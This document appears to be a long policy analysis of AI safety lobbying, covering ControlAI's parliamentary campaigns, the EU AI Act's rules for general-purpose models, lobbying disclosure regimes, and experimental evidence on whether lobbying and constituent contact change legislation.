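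The Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argues more convincingly that because Britain does not build the leading models, American companies might withhold them if it made independent testing compulsory (Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Smith cites research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. The EU has an AI law and Britain does not, so the difference of four percentage points gives a rough idea of how much a law might reduce access, though the two markets differ in many other ways.

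On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact", by November 2027. It would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI away from bad actors. Asked about a British AI bill, he said that common principles should come before national laws, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

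ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office, and Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who supports the group, had led a Commons debate on AI risks 11 days earlier. But the commentator Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, attributes Burnham's new urgency to a cyberattack on the benefits department and a warning letter from the government's AI Security Institute.

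### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI also uses its method abroad, where it can now show politicians a list of British supporters. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 offices in about the same time.

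ControlAI's Canadian supporters endorse a more extensive request than its British ones. Their statement asks Canada to negotiate an international ban with a "trust but verify" system of checks, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*. The German campaign was at a much earlier stage. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Germany showed one named supporter, Matthias David Mieves, and asked Canada rather than Germany to negotiate, apparently because someone had copied the Canadian text.

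### General-purpose models in the EU AI Act

In Brussels, the Future of Life Institute worked on a law that was certain to pass in some form. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated AI by its use. Software for screening job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk and had to meet strict requirements. The draft barely covered general-purpose models, which have no single use. A small company that built a recruitment tool on such a model would have been responsible for flaws that only the model's developer could fix.

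The institute therefore asked legislators to put duties on the developers of general-purpose models themselves. The Future Society, another AI governance nonprofit, and many academics and digital rights groups pressed for the same thing. The argument was about who should bear the cost of compliance, so a legislator could accept it without believing that AI might cause a catastrophe.

In late 2021, a compromise text from the Council, where national governments negotiate, mentioned general-purpose systems mainly to exempt them. By December 2022 the governments had agreed to cover them but left the details for later. The European Parliament voted for specific duties in June 2023, after ChatGPT had made the gap in the original draft obvious. The institute had been making its case for nearly two years by then, but ChatGPT probably influenced more legislators than any lobbyist did.

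The large American developers wanted the AI Act's duties to fall on companies that used a model for risky purposes. OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In June 2023 more than 150 executives, many from large European companies, signed a letter warning that Parliament's version of the Act would damage Europe's competitiveness.

The most serious challenge came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the legal duties on these models with codes of conduct that would at first carry no penalties. France and Germany each had a promising start-up to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022. Negotiators still kept binding duties in the deal they reached that December.

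| Who is covered | Duties that survived |
|---|---|
| All developers of general-purpose models | Keep technical documentation; give information to companies that build on the model; have a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training data |
| Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 training calculations | All of the above, plus evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack |

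Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models pose systemic risk, which helped companies such as Mistral. The Act also kept codes, but as a way for companies to show that they comply with the law. The duty to reduce systemic risks goes further than California's SB 53, which mainly requires a company to follow its own written plan. The Act's computing threshold is also a tenth of the one American states later chose. However, the Act has no licensing system and does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

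### British and European disclosure rules

Comparing what the two sides spend on lobbying is much harder in Europe than in the United States.

| | US federal rules | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers | Groups and firms whose lobbyists pass thresholds of time and money | Consultants who lobby ministers or the most senior officials for clients | Groups that want access such as meetings with commissioners |
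| Spending | Quarterly totals | None | Companies give yearly costs in bands; noncommercial groups give their whole budget and main funders |
| Meetings | Chambers and agencies, but not individual legislators | Ministers' meetings | Meetings of commissioners, senior officials and members of Parliament |

Meta has declared lobbying costs of about €10 million a year in the EU's Transparency Register. A nonprofit such as the Future of Life Institute declares its total budget, which includes research, grants and work on other continents, so the register doesn't show how far Meta outspent it on the AI Act. The register does show more about who funds nonprofits than disclosures under American law do.

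The British lobbying register does not cover in-house lobbyists. ControlAI does its own lobbying and mostly meets backbenchers, whose meetings are not published, so the public knows about this work largely because ControlAI chooses to publicise it. The records of ministers' meetings are more informative. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry had nearly nine meetings for every one with anyone else. The imbalance is large, and it matters because ministers decide what goes into a bill, though they also have good reasons to meet companies.

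### Smaller campaigns and the American model

Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, asked its government to create an AI safety institute. Australia had agreed at an international summit in May 2024 to work towards creating such institutes, so advocates could remind ministers that it did not yet have one. The government announced an institute in November 2025. A week later, it published a national AI plan that relied on existing laws instead of the mandatory rules it had earlier proposed for high-risk AI. As in Britain, advocates found it easier to get an expert body than a binding law.

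Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, which works in Spanish-speaking countries, has focused on disaster planning. In 2023 it proposed a plan for feeding Argentina if a nuclear war or huge volcanic eruption blocked sunlight for years. Argentina is a major food exporter, so a plan there could also help other countries. The proposal gave officials a concrete plan to use, but it did not lead to a law.

Global Shield, the organisation most closely connected to the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, started partly to get other governments to adopt similar laws. No other country appears to have passed one by December 2026. This may matter less than it seems, because a government that already keeps a national risk register, as Britain does, can add global catastrophic risks to it without legislation. But a minister can also remove them without legislation, whereas the US government must keep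 repeating its assessment unless Congress repeals the requirement.

### What parliaments and Congress reward

A British government with a majority controls most of the Commons timetable, so a proposal the prime minister supports can become law within months, while one supported by 125 parliamentarians may never get a vote. Backbenchers can still force debates, propose amendments and question ministers in public, and ControlAI's method is suited to getting them to do so. It is less suited to passing a law over ministers' objections, since MPs usually vote with their party.

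Members of Congress have more independence and larger staffs than British MPs, so an outside group can help an individual legislator write a serious bill. Two senior senators could get the catastrophic-risk law into a defence act. Sobel had no comparable way to get a bill past an unwilling government. But congressional leaders have less control over what passes than a British prime minister does, so persuading them does not guarantee a law either.

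Campaign money also matters less in Britain, where the law limits what candidates, parties and outside campaigners may spend on elections. Neither ControlAI nor an AI company could legally threaten MPs with the kind of advertising that Leading the Future bought against Alex Bores.

The EU combines features of both systems. The Commission alone can propose most laws, but the Parliament and national governments then rewrite them, often over several years. This favours groups that can keep staff in Brussels and supply exact wording at each stage. The Future of Life Institute could lobby all three on general-purpose models, but so could the companies. In November 2023 the companies could put the whole agreement at risk by persuading only a few large governments.

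## Evidence on whether lobbying changes legislation

A group that lobbies for a law and gets it cannot observe what would have happened without its lobbying. Britain's AI clause of October 2026, for example, may be partly due to ControlAI's campaign, the Hugging Face break-in or plans that ministers already had. Campaigners, MPs and officials all have a reason to claim credit.

Groups also choose which causes to support, and backing likely winners inflates their record, as it did for the super PACs that supported candidates in safe seats. Choosing whom to support can also hide a donor's influence. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, point out that donors may give most to legislators whose support is in doubt. Donations that changed these legislators' minds could then look ineffective, because the recipients might still be less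 supportive than legislators who had needed no persuading. Kalla and Broockman cite a review in which over 75% of the research on campaign money was inconclusive or contradicted expectations.

Lobbying's effect is also harder to detect when opponents lobby too. If a safety group and a technology company each spend an extra $1 million on opposite sides of the same bill, the outcome may not change, yet either of them might have lost by staying out. Butler and Miller (2022), in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?*, write that few studies connect lobbying with the final outcomes of bills, partly because few legislatures publish which groups lobbied on each one.

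### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Most accounts of lobbying concern famous fights, which are unlikely to be typical. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues instead drew organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to those that lobbied most. They asked a lobbyist at each one about the last issue he or she had worked on. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. Between 1999 and 2002 they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. They sorted the participants into 214 "sides", each made up of people who wanted the same outcome, and followed every issue for about four years.

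A group's resources barely predicted whether it would win. The correlations between success and campaign donations, lobbying spending, membership and other resources were all below 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The richer side of an issue won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on how the researchers measured wealth.

Money mattered so little partly because rich and poor groups often worked together, and partly because opposing sides tended to have similar resources. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance. On 12 of these, the richer side wanted a new policy and got one on five, about the rate of change across all the issues. On the other seven, the richer side opposed change and prevented it on six.

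Defending existing policy was a much bigger advantage. Policy stayed the same on nearly 70% of issues after two years and on 60% after four. When it did change, the change was usually large. A group could therefore lobby for years without success and then get most of what it wanted at once.

Baumgartner and colleagues also estimated how a side's chances of success over the first two years varied with its resources and the position of the president's administration, holding other factors constant.

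| Situation | Chance of keeping the existing policy | Chance of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Side is poor relative to its opponents (20th percentile) | 76% | 17% |
| Side is rich relative to its opponents (80th percentile) | 94% | 32% |
| Administration does not oppose the side | 88% | 24% |
| Administration opposes the side | 29% | 6% |

On these figures, the administration's opposition hurts more than a lack of money. But presidents may avoid fights they expect to lose, which could explain some of the apparent effect. The advantage of money also faded over four years.

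Even a popular cause with rich backers and no organised opponents can fail. *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007) describes a campaign to abolish a 3% tax on telephone bills. Nearly 100 groups supported it, and the House passed the bill in May 2000 with only two votes against. But Senate leaders had other priorities, and by the time a new Congress met, the budget surplus that would have paid for the cut was gone. The proposed $30 billion for pandemic prevention failed in 2021 for similar reasons.

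The study offers some encouragement to small advocacy groups. Citizens' groups spent an average of about $178,000 on lobbying, compared with more than $1 million for corporations, but they won seven of 16 contests when they joined with unions or professional associations against business alone. The study cannot show that money is harmless, because existing policy may itself result from earlier lobbying, and a rich interest that keeps a subject off the agenda would not appear in the sample.

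### Emails and calls from constituents

Experiments can separate the effect of lobbying from the choice of whom to lobby, because researchers decide at random which legislators to contact. Daniel Bergan of Michigan State University worked with a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. The coalition asked its supporters to email some legislators but not others. The experiment covered 120 state legislators, according to 50CAN's *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide for education campaigners. Bergan says in MSUToday's *Ask the expert* that the emails raised support on the critical votes by about 20 percentage points.

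That is a very large effect for an average of about three emails per legislator. The essay *Writing Your Representatives* offers a plausible explanation: each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. Three emails on one bill may be more than a member usually gets.

*Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) reports a second experiment, on a phone campaign for a bill that would require Michigan schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. Callers rang members of the public, told them about a boy who had killed himself after an assault, and offered to connect them to their legislator for free. The campaign aimed to send each targeted legislator 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. Among 148 legislators, being targeted raised the chance of voting for the bill by about 12 percentage points. More calls did not increase the effect, so hearing from a few voters may be enough.

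Both experiments measured real votes, which makes them unusually relevant to lawmaking. But each covered one bill in one state, and in Michigan there was little other campaigning on the subject. Jeff Smith, a former Missouri state senator, similarly found in his own analysis that contact from constituents had a substantial effect on policy. He found no statistically significant effect from campaign contributions.

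### Donors and access to Congress

Contributions may still get a group into better meetings. In the summer of 2013 Kalla and Broockman worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group asked 191 House offices to each meet about a dozen of its local members, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The emails to 64 offices, chosen at random, called these members "local campaign donors", while the emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents".

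The donors met the member of Congress or the chief of staff in eight of the 64 offices (12.5%), compared with three of 127 (2.4%) for people described only as constituents. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the counts are small. Describing people as donors made much less difference to whether an office granted any meeting (48% against 43%).

The emails did not mention any donations to the legislator being contacted, so a history of political giving was enough to attract senior people. Staff might also have taken the mention of donors as a sign that the group cared more about the bill. The experiment provides little evidence about what the meetings achieved, because only nine of the 191 members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and the House never voted on it.

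### Four experiments with lobbyists

In *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer tested whether lobbyists can win support by giving legislators useful information. They ran four experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018.

The first experiment covered 81 members of a southern state's lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. A disabled veteran who knew the legislature well met 22 of the 24 members assigned to him and explained four of the bills to each. Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he explained, compared with 16.3% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the bills, the gap was −1.2 percentage points with a standard error of 2.1, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 3. That rules out an effect as large as those in New Hampshire and Michigan, but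 not a small benefit.

The other three experiments were in a northern state, with 210, 206 and 196 legislators. A college's lobbyist, and later the president of a trade association for colleges, sent information about student aid and building grants. They asked legislators to post a message of support on Twitter, and the researchers counted the posts. In two of the experiments, support was slightly lower among legislators who received the information. In the last one, nobody in either group posted a message.

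One of the legislature's own staff gave other southern members the same briefings on veterans' bills, and they cosponsored 26.7% of the bills. This rate was high partly because the staffer had by chance received more of the popular bills. The adjusted effect was only 4 points, with a standard error of 3.1, so chance could easily explain it. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists. An earlier experiment in the same legislature supports this, but their own result is weak evidence for it.

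### What could explain the different results

| Experiment | Contact | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bergan, New Hampshire | About three emails from constituents | Votes | Up 20 points |
| Bergan and Cole, Michigan | Planned 22 to 65 calls from constituents | Vote on the bill | Up 12 points |
| Kalla and Broockman, Congress | A request that mentioned donors | Meeting with the member or chief of staff | 12.5% against 2.4% |
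| Camp and colleagues, southern state | A briefing from an advocate | Cosponsorship | No clear effect |
| Camp and colleagues, northern state | Research sheets or emails from lobbyists | Posts on Twitter | No clear effect |

The main difference is probably who sends the message. A legislator can learn something about the next election from a constituent's email, whereas a lobbyist's fact sheet shows what the lobbyist's employer wants. Camp and colleagues cite a field experiment by Yan that fits this explanation. Calls from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

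The lobbyists in these four experiments were promoting largely finished proposals. They might have had more influence earlier, when bills were still being drafted or chosen for hearings. In the northern state, the researchers also had to exclude party leaders or holders of key posts, in one experiment because the lobbyist could not risk not contacting the leaders. The experiments therefore often left out the legislators whose support mattered most.

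The third possibility is that one or two contacts are too few. Experienced lobbyists say their influence comes from long relationships, which a short experiment cannot create. In another study that Camp and colleagues cite, lobbyists changed legislators' public positions when they took staff to dinner but not when they met them in the capitol building. The relationship theory is plausible, but lobbyists who sell their contacts have an interest in promoting it.

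### Extinction warnings and concrete harms

In an experiment published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff worked with an AI policy think tank to email more than 7,000 US state legislators about AI. Some emails told a story and others offered expert information. Although AI is a technical subject, the stories were about as effective as the expert information at getting legislators to engage, for example by clicking on a link or signing up for a webinar. But legislators who engage may only be curious, and may still vote against AI bills.

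Warnings of extinction do poorly at getting the public to act. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, published a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about various harms from AI, and the researchers indexed their willingness to act on each. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation.

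Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States found that stories about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. This is evidence against the complaint that extinction warnings distract the public from bias or misinformation. It is weaker evidence about Congress, where hearings and staff time are limited. The experiments also measured opinions, and people can become more worried without doing anything.

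Climate messages can improve people's opinion of the cause while making them less likely to act on it. 50CAN describes two experiments, with a total of 101,451 people, in which an environmental group added a paragraph to its usual email. Warning readers about threats to their food or health made them more favourable to the environmental cause, but reduced petition signatures by 15% and 13% respectively. A later experiment found that describing the health benefits of clean energy increased signatures, whereas describing the current harm reduced them. Food and health risks are already concrete threats, so making AI risk more concrete may not be enough to get people to act.

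Legislators may respond differently from the public. Nearly half of the British parliamentarians ControlAI met signed a statement about the risk of extinction, but ControlAI had no comparison group of parliamentarians who heard about fraud or child safety instead. The warning may have persuaded those who signed, or they may have signed despite it because they wanted some kind of AI regulation.

### Applying the findings to AI

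The New Hampshire and Michigan results probably overstate what an email campaign about AI could do in Congress. Neblo (2025) testified to the House that offices receive more and more messages and have few ways of working out what constituents mean. Staff take many of these messages less seriously because sending them requires little effort. Emails from ControlAI's British subscribers also had little effect.

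*Writing Your Representatives* extrapolates from the experiments to Congress. It conservatively assumes a smaller effect than the experiments found, adjusts for population, and doubles the number of messages because Congress gets more attention. Its median estimate is that changing the outcome of one vote takes 2.2 million messages and costs $58 million, mostly in volunteers' time. The cost estimates range from $4 million to $500 million. The calculation assumes that each message has the same small effect, although in Michigan 65 calls worked no better than 22. If most of the effect comes from the first few messages, sending millions more will add almost nothing.

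Few legislators have staff who specialise in AI, which could make outside experts more useful than they were on veterans' bills or student aid. AI safety groups have had their clearest role in drafting bills, as sponsors of California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and the experiments with lobbyists did not test that kind of work. But a legislator who cannot check a technical claim has good reason to distrust anyone with a strong interest in the answer. In one standard theory of lobbying, information has little effect if legislators consider the lobbyist's goals extreme, and a group that wants to ban superintelligence may well seem extreme. AI companies also know more about their own models than any nonprofit does, so a shortage of expertise in Congress helps them too.

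The federal record fits quite well with the finding that defenders of existing policy have an advantage. Safety groups were on the winning side in July 2025, when they wanted to leave state AI laws alone, but no federal law on frontier AI has passed. The administration's opposition to state rules is a further handicap and probably contributed to the failure of Utah's bill. Baumgartner and colleagues' percentages come from a less polarised Congress more than 20 years ago, so they are a poor basis for predicting the chances of any particular AI bill.

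Since 2026 the safety groups have also faced large election spending by Leading the Future. Its money may not decide what passes, since the study of 98 issues suggests that rich opponents often cancel each other out, and the safety groups now have rich donors too. But none of the experiments tested how legislators act when they fear a $10 million advertising campaign. The 2026 election results can't show this either, because the swing to the Democrats explains so many of them.

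Advocacy groups could produce better evidence themselves at little cost. If ControlAI chose at random which legislators to approach first, it could compare them with those it had not yet approached. It could also choose at random whether to begin each meeting with extinction or with a harm that constituents already complain about, and then count amendments and votes as well as signatures.

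## Arguments for and against lobbying by research organisations

A research organisation would have to decide whether lobbying was worth the staff time and the risk to its reputation even if it could measure exactly what the lobbying achieved. Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy until it ran out of money, has argued at length that lobbying is worth both.

### Too many researchers?

Green-Lowe (2025), in *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, argues that American groups working on AI governance should have more advocates than researchers. In spring 2025 he used their websites and LinkedIn pages to sort their staff by job title, and counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He says AI companies keep most of the profit from releasing a model early, while other people suffer most of the harm if it proves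 dangerous. In his view, researchers already understand that problem well enough, and fixing it takes political pressure.

His other premise is that policy research helps mainly through the people who take it to legislators, so it achieves little when few people do this. A simple model, which is not his, shows what this implies for staffing. Suppose a field's influence is *A* × (1 + *kR*), where *A* is the number of advocates, *R* is the number of researchers, and *k* is the proportion by which each researcher improves every advocate's work. With *N* staff in total, influence peaks when *A* = *N*/2 + 1/(2*k*), so in this model advocates should make up at least half the field, however useful the research is. With 258 people and a *k* of 1%, the best split is 179 advocates and 79 researchers.

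Green-Lowe kept his list private, so outsiders can't easily check how he sorted people. But he explained his main choices, and readers can see how much they matter.

| Change to the count | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.6 |
| Include the 10 staff of his own group, all as advocates | 3.1 |
| Include the 22 staff of the research group Epoch AI as researchers | 4.0 |
| Include 64 researchers at three British groups | 4.8 |
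| Researchers spend 10% of their time on advocacy, at half an advocate's effectiveness | 2.8 |
| Researchers spend 30% of their time on advocacy, at full effectiveness | 1.2 |

Only the last assumption nearly removes the imbalance. It is probably too generous for academics, but not for everyone he counted, since he classed policy analysts as researchers and many of them brief officials as part of their job. The count is also old. Safety groups have since spent tens of millions of dollars on elections, and the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours has published Matt Beard's *Advocacy to shape the trajectory of AI* (2026), which says that advocates "drive real change".

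The weakest part of the argument is the premise that research matters only by helping advocates. Research can also show that a proposed law would do harm, in which case more advocacy for it would make things worse. A good paper may also still be useful in five years, by which time an aide who attended a lobbying meeting has probably left Congress. Green-Lowe exempts technical safety research from his complaint because he expects companies to adopt most of its good ideas without political pressure.

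Green-Lowe is more persuasive when he complains, in his replies to critics, that the field produces many general ideas but has no process for comparing them, choosing a few and writing those up as bills. Moving researchers into drafting would help fill that gap and would use more of their existing skills than moving them into lobbying.

### A small chance of a large effect

The Center for AI Policy never expected Congress to pass its model bill quickly. Green-Lowe argued that even a small chance of preventing a disaster was worth the money. He values a life at $1 million, so a 0.1% chance of saving a billion people is worth $1 trillion. He estimates that complying with his group's policies would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million.

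The stakes of catastrophic risk are so large that almost any campaign looks worthwhile, so a more ordinary example is a better test. Suppose a campaign costs $2 million and the law it promotes would bring society a net benefit of $1 billion. The campaign breaks even if it raises the chance of passage by 0.2 percentage points ($2 million ÷ $1 billion).

If there is a one-in-five chance that the law would do $1 billion of harm instead, its expected value falls to (0.8 × $1 billion) − (0.2 × $1 billion) = $600 million, and the campaign has to raise the chance of passage by 0.33 percentage points.

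| Chance that the law does equal harm | Expected value of the law | Increase in the chance of passage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1 billion | 0.2 points |
| 20% | $600 million | 0.33 points |
| 40% | $200 million | 1 point |
| 45% | $100 million | 2 points |
| 50% | Zero | Cannot break even |

The table also shows how much research can help a campaign. A study that justifiably lowered the estimated chance of harm from 40% to 20% would triple the law's expected value, which is as good as tripling the campaign's influence.

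Campaigns can also backfire. If a successful campaign raises the chance of passage by 1 point and a clumsy one lowers it by 1 point, a 40% rate of clumsy campaigns leaves an average gain of 0.2 points. With that gain, a campaign only breaks even if the law is certain to do good. If the law has a one-in-five chance of doing harm, the campaign must backfire no more than a third of the time to break even.

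Breaking even is also a low standard, because the $2 million could pay for something else. If the best alternative produced $10 of benefit per dollar, the campaign for the certainly good law would have to add 2 points rather than 0.2.

The existential-risk researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp distrust this kind of calculation because, they argue in *Democratising Risk* (2024), numbers make guesses about very unlikely events look scientific. The 0.2-percentage-point difference in the example is too small to measure in practice. If 5% of similar bills normally passed, a trial would need roughly 190,000 bills with a campaign and 190,000 without one to detect it reliably.

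Cremer and Kemp also raise the problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to be a wizard and offers you 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for your wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the prize is so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value even if the chance he can deliver is tiny. Cremer and Kemp see the same fault in a calculation by Bostrom, in which a 1% chance of 10^54 future people makes even a minuscule cut in extinction risk worth more than saving a billion lives. They suggest setting a threshold of plausibility and not spending much on risks below it.

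This objection does not defeat the case for the $2 million campaign, since 0.2 percentage points is not a minuscule chance and many ordinary laws bring benefits of $1 billion. It is stronger against the trillion-dollar version, because when the stakes are that high, a 0.1% chance that the law makes a catastrophe more likely cancels out a 0.1% chance that it prevents one.

Green-Lowe answers several arguments that a law might do such harm. He argues that audits should not drive smaller rivals out, because a company that can spend $1 billion on computing can afford a $1 million audit. He also quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who dismissed companies' threats to leave the country as "just theater". A commenter on the essay replied that investment could still gradually move abroad while the companies stayed.

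These answers work better for audits than for the broad emergency powers in his group's first bill. Cremer and Kemp cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the size of the disaster. The governments may have differed in other ways, but the finding still gives reason to doubt that drastic powers reliably save lives.

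### Honest inquiry

A group that lobbies needs allies, and allies do not want to hear that their bill might not work. Suppose a think tank finds, a week before a vote, that the audits it has been promoting would miss the most dangerous models. Publishing the result would anger the bill's sponsor and help its opponents, and the think tank could easily excuse waiting until after the vote.

If groups often report unfavourable results as favourable, their research loses much of its value to legislators. Suppose half of all proposed safety rules work, and a careful study gives the right answer 80% of the time. When an honest group reports a favourable result, the rule has an 80% chance of working. If the group reports half of its unfavourable results as favourable, the chance is only 60%. A legislator who can't tell the two kinds of group apart has to discount reports from both. *Integrity in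 AI Governance and Advocacy* raises a related concern that people in AI safety who hide part of what they believe make it harder for everyone else to be honest.

In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026), who designed ControlAI's plan for briefing legislators, argues that many policy organisations and think tanks say too little about extinction because they want to look respectable. He says most policymakers have never heard the argument about extinction, so they need information more than careful persuasion. ControlAI's success in collecting British signatures gives his view some support. However, a campaign group that is open about its fears can still fail to mention the weaknesses of its bill.

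Lobbying can also improve research. Zvi Mowshowitz could spot the flaw in the Center for AI Policy's proposed criminal penalties because the group had written out its licensing plan in legal clauses. That flaw would not have been visible in a paper that only recommended licensing.

The usual way to keep lobbying from biasing research is to put the two in separate organisations. American tax law already encourages this, but a charity and its action fund can share leaders, donors and opinions, so the researchers know which results the lobbyists need. Real separation would require different boards and funders, and researchers would have to be free to publish findings that undermine the lobbyists' bills. However, lobbyists who rarely talk to researchers may lack technical expertise, as the Center for AI Policy did.

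Groups can publish their reasoning so that others can see how they got from the evidence to the bill. This helps only if somebody outside the movement reads it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that has built its own system for training researchers, funding them and publishing their work, largely outside academia. A group could get outside scrutiny by paying hostile experts to review a proposal before it starts lobbying.

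Stating uncertainty is the remedy that takes the fewest resources, but it is probably the hardest to keep up, because opponents will quote every doubt and a busy aide may remember nothing else. A group can make the practice harder to abandon by announcing in advance what would change its mind. For example, it could say before a study begins that it will stop supporting a testing requirement if the tests miss more than half of the dangerous behaviour that researchers plant in a model.

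*A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* considers the same problem for a whole political bloc. Its author, who had donated to Alex Bores's campaign, wants a powerful coalition on AI but fears that the naive ways of building one would destroy what is good about the rationalists, a community devoted to clear reasoning that overlaps with AI safety.

### Parties and opponents

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, made the fullest case against public campaigning in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025). He argues that an organised mass movement would endanger the AI safety field's two political assets, genuine public support and respected experts.

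His main example is the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws. He thinks the public opposition influenced senators because they believed it was spontaneous. If safety funders had spent the previous year organising it, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed all of it as manufactured, including the calls that people would have made anyway.

A movement is also hard to redirect. People join to support a simple demand and may see any change to it as betrayal, while good AI policy changes with the technology. A movement founded to stop AI at the level of GPT-4 would have an obsolete demand today. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction is falling. Leicht therefore expects broader anger at technology companies to take over the movement. He accepts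 that radical protesters can make moderates look reasonable, but only if the public sees the two as separate, which is difficult when the same donors fund both.

Later events partly support Leicht. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April on a declaration of AI policy priorities whose supporters included Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders, along with labour unions and a conservative think tank. With supporters this politically varied, the issue is not yet partisan. But the newspaper noted that the new allies do not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears, which is how Leicht thought a movement would begin to drift.

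Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* supports allying with people who worry about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance. It argues that these worries are connected to loss of control and could bring existential risk into legislation that would otherwise leave it out. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* is less hopeful, arguing that there is little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, residents protesting against a data centre and researchers who write about superintelligence.

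*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* proposes that advocates argue about licensing, treaties and control of computing power, because they can't avoid these subjects, but keep their opinions on immigration or the Middle East to themselves. An individual can follow this rule fairly easily, but a coalition will find it harder, because a member such as a union that joins to protect jobs brings a second cause with it.

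Leicht would prefer several narrow groups that speak for particular people. His model is Encode, because it combined a youth organisation with work on child sexual abuse material. Utah's HB 286, which its sponsor presented as a child protection bill, showed the appeal and the limits of this approach.

Quiet persuasion can make an issue partisan too. Safety advocates worked with the Biden administration on its 2023 executive order, and a commenter on Green-Lowe's essay argued that the administration's adoption of their ideas was enough to turn Republicans against them. Green-Lowe thought the hostility was real but shallow. Republican staff had told him they did not oppose reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting for President Trump's position. He still considered the order a mistake, because it cut the risk only slightly and made a bipartisan law harder to pass. The damage was evidently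 not permanent, as Republicans such as Tom Cotton and Jay Obernolte have since sponsored safety bills.

As precautions, he would insist on sponsors from both parties, check open letters for insults to either party, and hire staff from both. He thinks most advocates could learn to avoid partisan language with about four hours of training.

A public defeat might also discourage other legislators. Green-Lowe quotes Leicht's concern that if even California would not enact a fairly modest safety bill, politicians elsewhere might conclude that the case for one was weak. Green-Lowe replies that advocates who warned of disaster for years without proposing a law would look insincere. Events since the SB 1047 veto favour Green-Lowe's view, because California, New York and Illinois all passed weaker versions of the bill within two years.

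Louder campaigns may also alienate people whose help the movement needs. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argues that activists tend to promote hostility because stories about enemies attract attention. Hostility matters more in AI than in most industries, since safety groups have allies and donors among employees of the leading companies. But civility will not prevent opposition from people who stand to lose money, as Leading the Future's attacks on Alex Bores suggest.

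Private lobbying suited the 2022 catastrophic-risk law, which cost little, better than it suited the $30 billion pandemic plan. Public campaigns can give politicians a reason to defend an expensive or contested bill, but campaigners then have less control over what the public asks for.

### Who chose them?

Cremer and Kemp published the first version of their criticism in December 2021, when she worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and he at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argue that the field's most influential works rest on three beliefs: that technologically enhanced people could live far better lives than ours, that total wellbeing should be as large as possible, and that the far future can matter more than the present. Few people hold all three. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only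 some of them would accept the belief about total wellbeing.

The field is also small and socially narrow. Its main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires provide much of its money. Cremer and Kemp call it elitist because its members are unrepresentative of the population yet have a growing influence on decisions that affect everyone.

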